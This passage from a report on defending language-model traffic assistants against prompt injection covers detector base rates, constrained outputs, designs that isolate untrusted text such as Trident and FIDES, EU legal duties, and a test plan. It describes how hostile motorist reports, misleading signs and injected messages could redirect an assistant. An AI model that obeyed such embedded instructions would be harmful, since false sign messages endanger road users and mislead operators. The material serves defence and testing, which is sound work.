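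P(attack | alarm) = (0.98 × π) ÷ (0.98 × π + 0.027 × (1 − π))

where π is the share of messages that are attacks. The table shows the result for 10,000 messages.

| Attacks among the messages | Attacks caught | Harmless messages blocked | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the test | 4,900 | 135 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 267 | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.98 | 270 | 0.4% |

In the last case, staff would have to look through about 270 harmless messages to find one attack. If the system discarded everything it blocked, the agency would lose those harmless messages, and one of them might report a truck stalled just before an intersection. It would be safer to show an operator the original blocked messages without passing them to the model, although the operator would then have to do some of the reading the model was meant to do.

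The best threshold also depends on how common attacks are, which the cost formula leaves out because it uses separate error rates for harmless and hostile messages. On the reported figures, raising the threshold from 0.42 to 0.55 would block about 150 fewer harmless messages in every 10,000. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the higher threshold would miss about one more attack in every 200,000 messages. At that rate, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if missing an attack is more than about 3,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless message. That might be true of an assistant that posts to signs automatically, but it is unlikely for one that only searches records.

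Harmless road messages may also trigger more false alarms than ordinary text because so many of them are commands. "Disregard the earlier detour" is a normal message from a road agency. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. An agency could build a similar set from its own advisories. Detectors also weaken against attackers who adapt to them, as Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) note in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*.

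### Fixed forms and restricted actions

Software can hold a model's output to a fixed form by ruling out any token that would break the form before it picks the next one. If a field allows only "stalled vehicle", "debris" or "crash", no input can make the model write anything else there, whether or not the software recognises an attack.

The protection depends on how much choice the form leaves. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a secure design for AI agents, measures this in bits. A field with *n* permitted answers carries at most

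log₂ *n* bits

An assistant that can choose one of 8 approved messages for one of 20 signs has 160 options, or about 7.3 bits. If it can instead write three lines of 18 characters from a 40-character alphabet, the text alone carries about 287 bits. Either output can pass a format check, but an attacker can compose their own message only when the assistant writes free text.

Even a one-bit output can do harm. A wrong answer to "Is the lane clear?" could send traffic towards a stopped truck. A system that restricts the form of a model's output therefore also needs to check the consequences. *LIDSA* (2026) combines the two in a design for an intersection without traffic lights. The language model can give each approach only one of three roles: go, yield or share. A separate monitor tracks the vehicles. If two on conflicting paths enter the same small area, the monitor slows the later one to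 2 metres per second without consulting the model.

When a request goes beyond a limit, the software can reject it or reduce it to the nearest permitted value. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) describes a filter that shortens an excessive green to the permitted maximum. This keeps the signals working after an ordinary mistake, but an attacker who makes the model request a ten-minute green still gets the longest one allowed. The software should at least record the original request, because repeated excessive requests may indicate an attack.

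An output can be within limits and still be a poor choice. In *Agentic-V2X* (Papanikolaou-Ntais, Kaloxylos and Kanavos, 2026), a language model set priorities for sharing radio capacity among vehicles in a simulation, proposing new settings every 10 seconds of simulated time. Software checked that each proposal was within limits, and all 210 passed. A conventional controller then made small adjustments every 100 milliseconds.

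Even so, only 70.6 per cent of critical messages arrived on time with the language model's settings, compared with 75.1 per cent under a standard method that gave no service priority. The difference was not statistically significant, and the language model had the best average in the heaviest traffic. But in the lightest traffic, its settings, which the format check had accepted, delivered 84.4 per cent of critical messages on time, compared with 95.1 per cent under the standard method.

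The controller also checks results, restoring the previous settings if the delivery of critical messages gets worse for three intervals in a row. A road agency could apply a similar check to queue lengths. Such a check can catch a harmful setting that no fixed limit prohibits, though only after it has done some damage. The model took 8.36 seconds on average to produce its settings, and once took 16.8 seconds. Unlike a simulation, a live controller could not wait for a late answer and would have to continue with the old settings.

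### Training models to tell data from instructions

Fixed forms restrict what a model can write, but the attacker's text still reaches the model. Some researchers try to make the model treat that text as data. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) puts outside text in its own message type and trains the model to follow instructions only from the trusted types. *SecPO* (2026) uses the same separation and trains the model on simulated attacks.

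Both methods depend on the surrounding software keeping outside text in its own message type. This separation fails when an operator pastes a motorist's report into a chat window, because the report then becomes part of a trusted message. Even when the separation holds, an attacker can try to fool the model by making outside text look like a trusted message.

Training of this kind influences a model's behavior more strongly than prompting does, but it does not enforce limits. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds that it reduces the risk without eliminating it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends placing the checks on tool use outside the model, because language models still do not reliably separate instructions from data.

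A strict barrier between instructions and data might not be desirable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a more flexible system would have to find the instructions in its data and decide which to follow. An operator who asks an assistant to carry out the steps in the incident manual wants it to follow instructions in a retrieved document, but the assistant should not give the same authority to a comment someone has added to that document.

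### Keeping hostile text away from the model that acts

Other designs accept that a model may be deceived and separate reading untrusted text from the ability to act. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to achieve this, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

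In one design, the model commits to a plan before it reads any outside text. An assistant asked to warn drivers about a truck on one road might plan to read the reports, draft a warning and send it to a particular sign. A hostile report could not add a second sign or a search of confidential records to that plan. It could still change the wording of the warning, unless the sign accepts only approved messages.

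Another approach is to revoke an agent's tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs for agents that follow a fixed plan. If the system permanently revokes every tool an attacker could misuse by the time the first untrusted text arrives, the attack cannot leak anything that the plan would not have revealed anyway. If it revokes them a step later, the agent can act in between. The main proof assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call. The proofs cover only information leaks, not hijacked actions that leak nothing, such as posting a false sign message, which would worry a road agency more.

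Dongol's examples also show why an approval should apply to an exact message. If an operator approves a reply and the system treats this as permission to send whatever message comes next, an injected message could go out first and use up the approval. The system would then block the operator's reply. If the approval is valid only for the exact text, the system rejects the injected message unless it is identical.

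Many tasks cannot follow a fixed plan because the next step depends on what a report contains. Jacob and colleagues had one model read the untrusted text and send a second model, which acts, only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. For a shopping assistant, the first model turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, and the second received only the median scores and the number of reviews. They compared this design with an unprotected one on three tasks.

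| Task | Completed, unprotected | Completed, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The protection did not reduce performance when the important information fitted into a few fields. It reduced performance considerably for software bugs, whose written descriptions contain details that the fields left out. In a traffic report, the location of a stalled truck and the number of blocked lanes fit into a form, but a motorist's remark that the truck smells of petrol may not. The form could include an "other" option that sends the original report to an operator.

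*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. The labels follow the data through every step, and ordinary software blocks a consequential action if untrusted data could have influenced it. To avoid blocking everything, FIDES can store a report under a name, which the acting model passes on without reading the contents. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a test set of mostly office tasks, when it had suitable rules, but some attacks got through when it used labels alone.

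### What separation costs

*Trident* uses three models. One plans the task, another reads untrusted text, and the third writes the permissions without seeing any of that text. Conventional software checks every output and counts the bits that pass from the reading model to the planning model. If the total is limited to *b* bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action, with the user's and models' choices held fixed.

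That limit is very loose in practice. In the main tests, the median task used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, and 19 bits allow more than 500,000 possibilities. Most of the protection came from hiding the text, restricting the actions and asking the user.

The tests covered 45 tasks in banking, office work, messaging and travel, and nearly all of them required the agent to make a decision based on untrusted text. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model. CaMeL writes a complete program before reading any data, while Progent adjusts its permissions as results arrive.

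| Design | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success if the user approves everything | Attack success if the user rejects every visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.9% | 12.9% | No approval step |
| CaMeL | 8.8% | 0% | No approval step |
| FIDES | 3.3% | 0% | No approval step |
| FIDES with approvals | 75.2% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Progent | 55.7% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Trident | 64.4% | 3.4% | 0% |

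The two strictest designs stopped every attack but completed few tasks, because they block most actions that depend on a report's contents. The other designs were more useful but relied on the user for part of their protection. Progent was the weakest of these because it reads outside text when it updates its permissions, and an attacker can use that text to widen those permissions.

FIDES with approvals completed more tasks than Trident in this comparison. With GPT-4.1, which followed 68.1 per cent of the attacks when unprotected, Trident completed 54.2 per cent of tasks and FIDES only 36.6 per cent. An agency therefore cannot choose a design without testing it on the model it plans to use.

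The last column assumes that the user catches every attack on the approval screen. Trident asked for approval about once per task, and fewer than one request in ten showed an attacker's action. Because most requests were legitimate, over-reliance is a risk here too, although Trident always shows the exact action and marks untrusted content.

Separation also takes time. An average task took 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those times are acceptable for a report on last month's crashes, but an operator responding to a stalled truck could probably post a prepared warning before the assistant finished.

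None of these designs can verify that a report is true, so a motorist's false claim can still reach the acting model as a valid answer. *Trident* also does not cover attacks that involve no tool, such as a misleading summary. An assistant that only summarises incidents for an operator would gain little from most of this protection, because the attacker wants to change the summary itself.

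## Testing and legal duties before deployment

A road agency that wanted to use a design like *Trident* would have to test it again on traffic reports, and the other systems described so far would also need retesting. Before putting any of them into service, an agency needs evidence about the exact combination of model, software and hardware it plans to install. The evidence should show how well the system describes ordinary traffic, how it behaves under attack, whether operators catch its mistakes, and what happens at the intersection when it fails.

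Little of this evidence is public. The Chinese field trial did not include attacks, and the results for Guarded-V2X are inconsistent. None of the studies described so far included an attack on a language model running at a real intersection.

### How often researchers test for security

Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026), in *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, examined whether researchers working on language models in mobility consider security. They searched a database of scientific papers and got 125 results. After removing duplicates, reviews and unrelated papers, they read the remaining 35 in full. Only two included any security measure. One, on traffic management, protects the integrity of its data, and the other, on dispatching vehicle fleets, blocks invalid or harmful prompts.

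Conti and colleagues also scored the papers on requirements from the EU's AI Act. A score of 1 means that a paper does not mention the requirement, 3 means that its authors assessed it once, and 5 means that they built it fully into their development process.

| Requirement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Defined accuracy metrics | 3.03 |
| Adversarial resilience | 1.57 |
| Cybersecurity protection | 1.17 |
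| Adversarial testing | 1.11 |

The results for adversarial testing are even weaker than the average suggests. With whole-number scores for 35 papers, the average and the published standard deviation of 0.53 are only possible if one paper scored 4, another scored 2, and the other 33 scored 1. The paper on fleet dispatching must have scored the 4, because it averaged 3.67 across the three vulnerability requirements.

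These scores describe mobility research in general. The 35 papers include forecasts of taxi demand and predictions of where a person will go next, and two list no language model among their methods. A lack of test results in a paper does not prove that a product is insecure, since a company may test its product without publishing the results. Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing by the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so most of these researchers had no legal duty to do it.

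Conti and colleagues write in one place that four papers discuss security without implementing anything, but they cite five papers there and also give five in their table and conclusion. They announce nine criteria but score only eight. These inconsistencies don't change the survey's main finding that researchers routinely measure accuracy but rarely test against an attacker.

### When the AI Act applies, and to whom

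The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include road traffic, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Conti and colleagues presented their survey in September 2026, after the amendment took effect, but it gives the earlier dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

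A system already in service by December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change, which matters to an agency that expects to update its model every year. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, give examples from road traffic. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly is high-risk, but a platform that analyses traffic flow without triggering any change is not. A tool that translates in real time between a control centre and drivers, a typical task for a language model, is also high-risk under the draft.

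Two further points in the draft could exclude many road systems from the high-risk category. First, a system is high-risk only if its user is a road authority or ITS operator that a member state has designated as a critical entity. The same signal software could therefore be high-risk in a capital city but not in a small town. Second, classification should take account of any backup that could prevent the harm. A vendor might cite the conflict monitor as such a backup, despite the gaps in its protection.

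An assistant used by a critical entity may also qualify for an exemption if it only prepares for someone else's assessment. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, providing general background information can qualify, but making a specific recommendation cannot. An assistant that finds the right page of the incident manual might therefore be exempt, while one that recommends a diversion would not be. The final guidelines may differ, because the draft predates the July amendment, which also narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component.

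### Who owes each duty

Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A road agency that builds an assistant for its own use is both. The table also includes two other EU laws. The NIS2 Directive covers the security of important organisations, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products with software or a digital connection.

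| Law | Who owes the duty | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life, including foreseeable misuse, and test against measures set in advance | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 |
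| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend it if it becomes dangerous | 2 December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Road authorities and ITS operators | Manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents | October 2024, through national law |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturer | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
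| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Manufacturer | Design products securely and supply security updates | 11 December 2027 |

An agency that buys an assistant for searching records and then connects it to traffic signals may turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one and unintentionally take on a provider's duties. The original supplier would normally have to give the agency documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. Under the European Union's amended text, the supplier does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The agency would then have to prove the system's safety without the supplier's help.

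Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the provision most relevant to the attacks in this field. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists tampering with training data or models, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not mention prompt injection, but a report containing hostile instructions is fairly clearly an input designed to cause a mistake. It is less clear whether a contractor with a valid account counts as an unauthorised third party. The most sensible reading is that permission to write advisories does not include permission to manipulate another agency's assistant, but a supplier could dispute this.

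The article also sets no acceptable attack success rate and leaves such details to technical standards that are not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management. The summary of the draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, repeats Article 15's list of attacks, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. Public consultation on this draft closed in July 2026, according to Germany's standards institute, DIN (2026), which gives November as the closing date for the draft on risk management.

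The provider of a road traffic system checks its own compliance. Among the systems listed in Annex III, the Act involves outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems. An agency that wants an independent test therefore has to arrange one itself or require it in the contract.

### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 applies to the organisation as a whole, so it can cover an office chatbot as well as a high-risk system. It generally applies to medium-sized and larger organisations, and to critical entities of any size. It excludes public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their work, which may leave out some towns that operate a few signals. Organisations within its scope must manage risks from suppliers, control access, plan for outages and check that their measures work. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures. After a significant incident,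 organisations must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after the notification. NIS2 is a directive, so the exact duties depend on national laws, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing theirs.

The Cyber Resilience Act places separate duties on the manufacturer of a connected roadside computer. Most of them begin on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty already covers older products, according to Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026). The manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report on an exploited flaw within 14 days of a fix becoming available (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). A flaw like the one Kaiser found in Jetson computers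 would fall under this duty if attackers were using it.

From December 2027, manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. This could be a problem for products that contain language models, because prompt injection is a known weakness without a complete fix. A manufacturer could argue that the weakness is not exploitable in its product because the software strictly limits what the model can do. That argument would be much easier to make for an assistant restricted to eight approved messages than for one that can write any text to signs.

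The amended AI Act treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it fulfils the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. The provider still has to show that the system is accurate and robust, including in rain or with a broken detector.

### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for road traffic, and its binding federal rules mostly concern traffic equipment and federal funding. The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices sets mandatory standards for signs and signals, whether a person or a model operates them. A federal regulation, 23 CFR Part 940, requires an agency that spends federal highway money on an ITS project to base the project on a systems engineering analysis, which must define requirements and identify suitable standards and testing procedures. The regulation doesn't mention attacks on language models, but an agency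 could include them in the tests.

A 2022 law will require covered operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The duty depends on a final rule from CISA, which had postponed it to 2026, so a road agency needs to check whether the rule is in force and applies to it. The generative AI profile that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024 is voluntary, like CISA's guidance on AI. Unlike Article 15, the profile names both direct and indirect prompt injection.

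States can set binding rules for their own departments, as California did with its risk assessment and Iowa with its ban. The scoring scheme in Texas's strategic plan is closer to internal guidance. An agency can also make voluntary guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract, for example by requiring a test for indirect prompt injection with a stated method and pass mark.

### What two security standards leave out

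Suppliers often cite ISO/SAE 21434 and IEC 62443 as evidence of security. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, from design to decommissioning. Engineers identify what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it and rate the risk. The same method would be useful for roadside equipment, but the standard doesn't cover it, so a certificate for a car's radio is not evidence that the roadside unit receiving its messages is secure.

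IEC 62443 suits a signal cabinet better because it covers industrial control systems. It has separate parts for the organisations that operate equipment, the companies that install it and the manufacturers that develop it. Its central idea is to group components with similar security needs into zones and control every connection between zones. In a signal cabinet, the language model and the signal controller would be in separate zones.

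Neither standard specifically addresses instructions hidden in a model's input. IEC 62443 requires a control system to validate the syntax and content of inputs that affect its actions. This works well for the length of a green light, which software can compare with a permitted range. A motorist's report has no such range, and a hostile sentence can have valid syntax. The standard does help limit the consequences of an attack, because it requires outputs to go to a predetermined state when the attack prevents normal operation. An agency that relies on either standard still has to add its own tests for hostile text and images.

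### A test plan for a roadside assistant

A hypothetical agency wants to install an assistant at 50 intersections. At each one, a computer in the cabinet runs a vision-language model that takes input from one camera and from motorists' reports. The model records the type and location of an incident on a fixed form and can propose one of eight authorized sign messages, which an operator must approve. It has no connection to the signal controller. The figures below are examples. An agency should set its own before the first test, so that nobody can lower a pass mark after seeing the results.

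The first tests take place on a bench, with the same compressed model and settings that will run in the cabinets.

| Case | What the testers do | What they measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Replay 1,000 labelled clips from the agency's cameras, including night, rain and snow | Missed incidents in each condition | No more than 5% in any condition |
| Hostile text | Send 300 different reports that contain instructions, some alongside genuine incidents | Wrong drafts, and incidents left off the form | None |
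| Text in view | Show 300 scenes with misleading signs at different sizes, distances and angles | Wrong descriptions and drafts | None |
| False reports | Report incidents that the camera does not show, and deny some that it does | Contradictions flagged for the operator | At least 95% |
| Harmless commands | Replay 1,000 genuine reports and advisories | Messages wrongly blocked | No more than 1% |
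| Overload | Make every clip look abnormal, then add a real crash | Time until the operator gets an alert | Under 30 seconds |

If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent. This holds only for attacks like those tested, so 300 small variations on one sentence would provide little evidence about other attacks. The testers should also run the same attacks with the protections switched off. If hardly any succeed then, the attacks are too weak to test the protections, as they were in Guarded-V2X's two-turn test.

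Real attackers learn from failure, so a separate team should get a copy of the system and two weeks to try to defeat it. The team's report will be most useful if it describes each successful attack and the effort it took, since a success rate would depend mainly on how often the team repeated attacks that worked. Given the results with printed signs, the assistant may well fail. If it does, the agency should remove the vulnerable function rather than relax the pass mark. For instance, it could stop the assistant from drafting messages from camera images alone.

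The next test measures how well operators catch the assistant's mistakes. Twenty operators each work a simulated busy shift and handle 60 drafts, three of which are wrong in ways an attacker might choose. They know that the assistant can make mistakes but not how many to expect. If they catch 54 of the 60 wrong drafts between them, the observed detection rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 95 per cent. The test should also include some incidents that the assistant leaves off its list.

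**Fallback trials.** Article 15 suggests backup or fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness. At a closed test site, technicians should cause each failure below on purpose:

- They disconnect the cabinet from the traffic management centre for an hour.
- They freeze the model while leaving its computer switched on, so that old results could pass for new ones.
- They cut the power during a software update.
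- They cancel the computer's credentials, as they would after a theft.

In every trial, the signals should keep running on their ordinary detectors and timing plans. The centre should get a warning within a minute that the assistant is unavailable, and any message already on a sign should expire at its set time. Operators should run part of a shift without the assistant to show that they can still find a stalled truck on the camera feeds.

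In the road trial, the assistant runs at five intersections for eight weeks with its output hidden from the operators, and staff compare its forms with the incident log. If each intersection has two incidents a week, the trial will cover 80 incidents. Even if the assistant misses none, its true miss rate could be as high as 3.7 per cent. The log may also omit incidents that nobody noticed, so staff should watch some of the footage themselves. The agency can then let operators at those five sites use the drafts for three months, including part of a winter, before it adds more sites. In the EU, a provider that tests a high-risk system on live roads before release also needs a real-world testing plan under Article 60 of the AI Act.

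**Monitoring.** The agency keeps the assistant's inputs, drafts and refused requests, together with each operator's decision. Every month, an engineer who did not approve the drafts checks 50 of them against other evidence. A falling rejection rate deserves attention because it could mean that the assistant is improving or that operators have stopped checking. The agency repeats the bench tests after any change to the model, its compression, its instructions or its tools, and runs at least the tests with images for a new camera position.

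**Withdrawal.** The duty operator can switch the assistant off at any time without asking for permission. The agency also sets conditions that leave no room for debate during an incident:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A message reaches a sign without approval | Switch off drafting at every site |
| The model's computer sends anything to a signal controller | Disconnect the computer and inspect every site with the same wiring |
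| Someone forces a cabinet open, or a software check fails | Cancel that computer's credentials and replace its software |
| A hostile report or sign changes a draft, even if the operator rejects it | Block that type of input everywhere until the team can no longer reproduce the attack |
| The monthly check finds more than two wrong drafts that operators approved | Suspend drafting and repeat the operator test |
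| The supplier stops issuing security updates | Remove the assistant before the last supported version expires |

An engineer who was not involved in the original approval decides when to switch the assistant back on. The engineer can do so only after the cause is known, the problem is fixed, and the assistant passes a repeat of the test that should have caught it. If no such test existed, the agency writes one and runs it at the other sites too.
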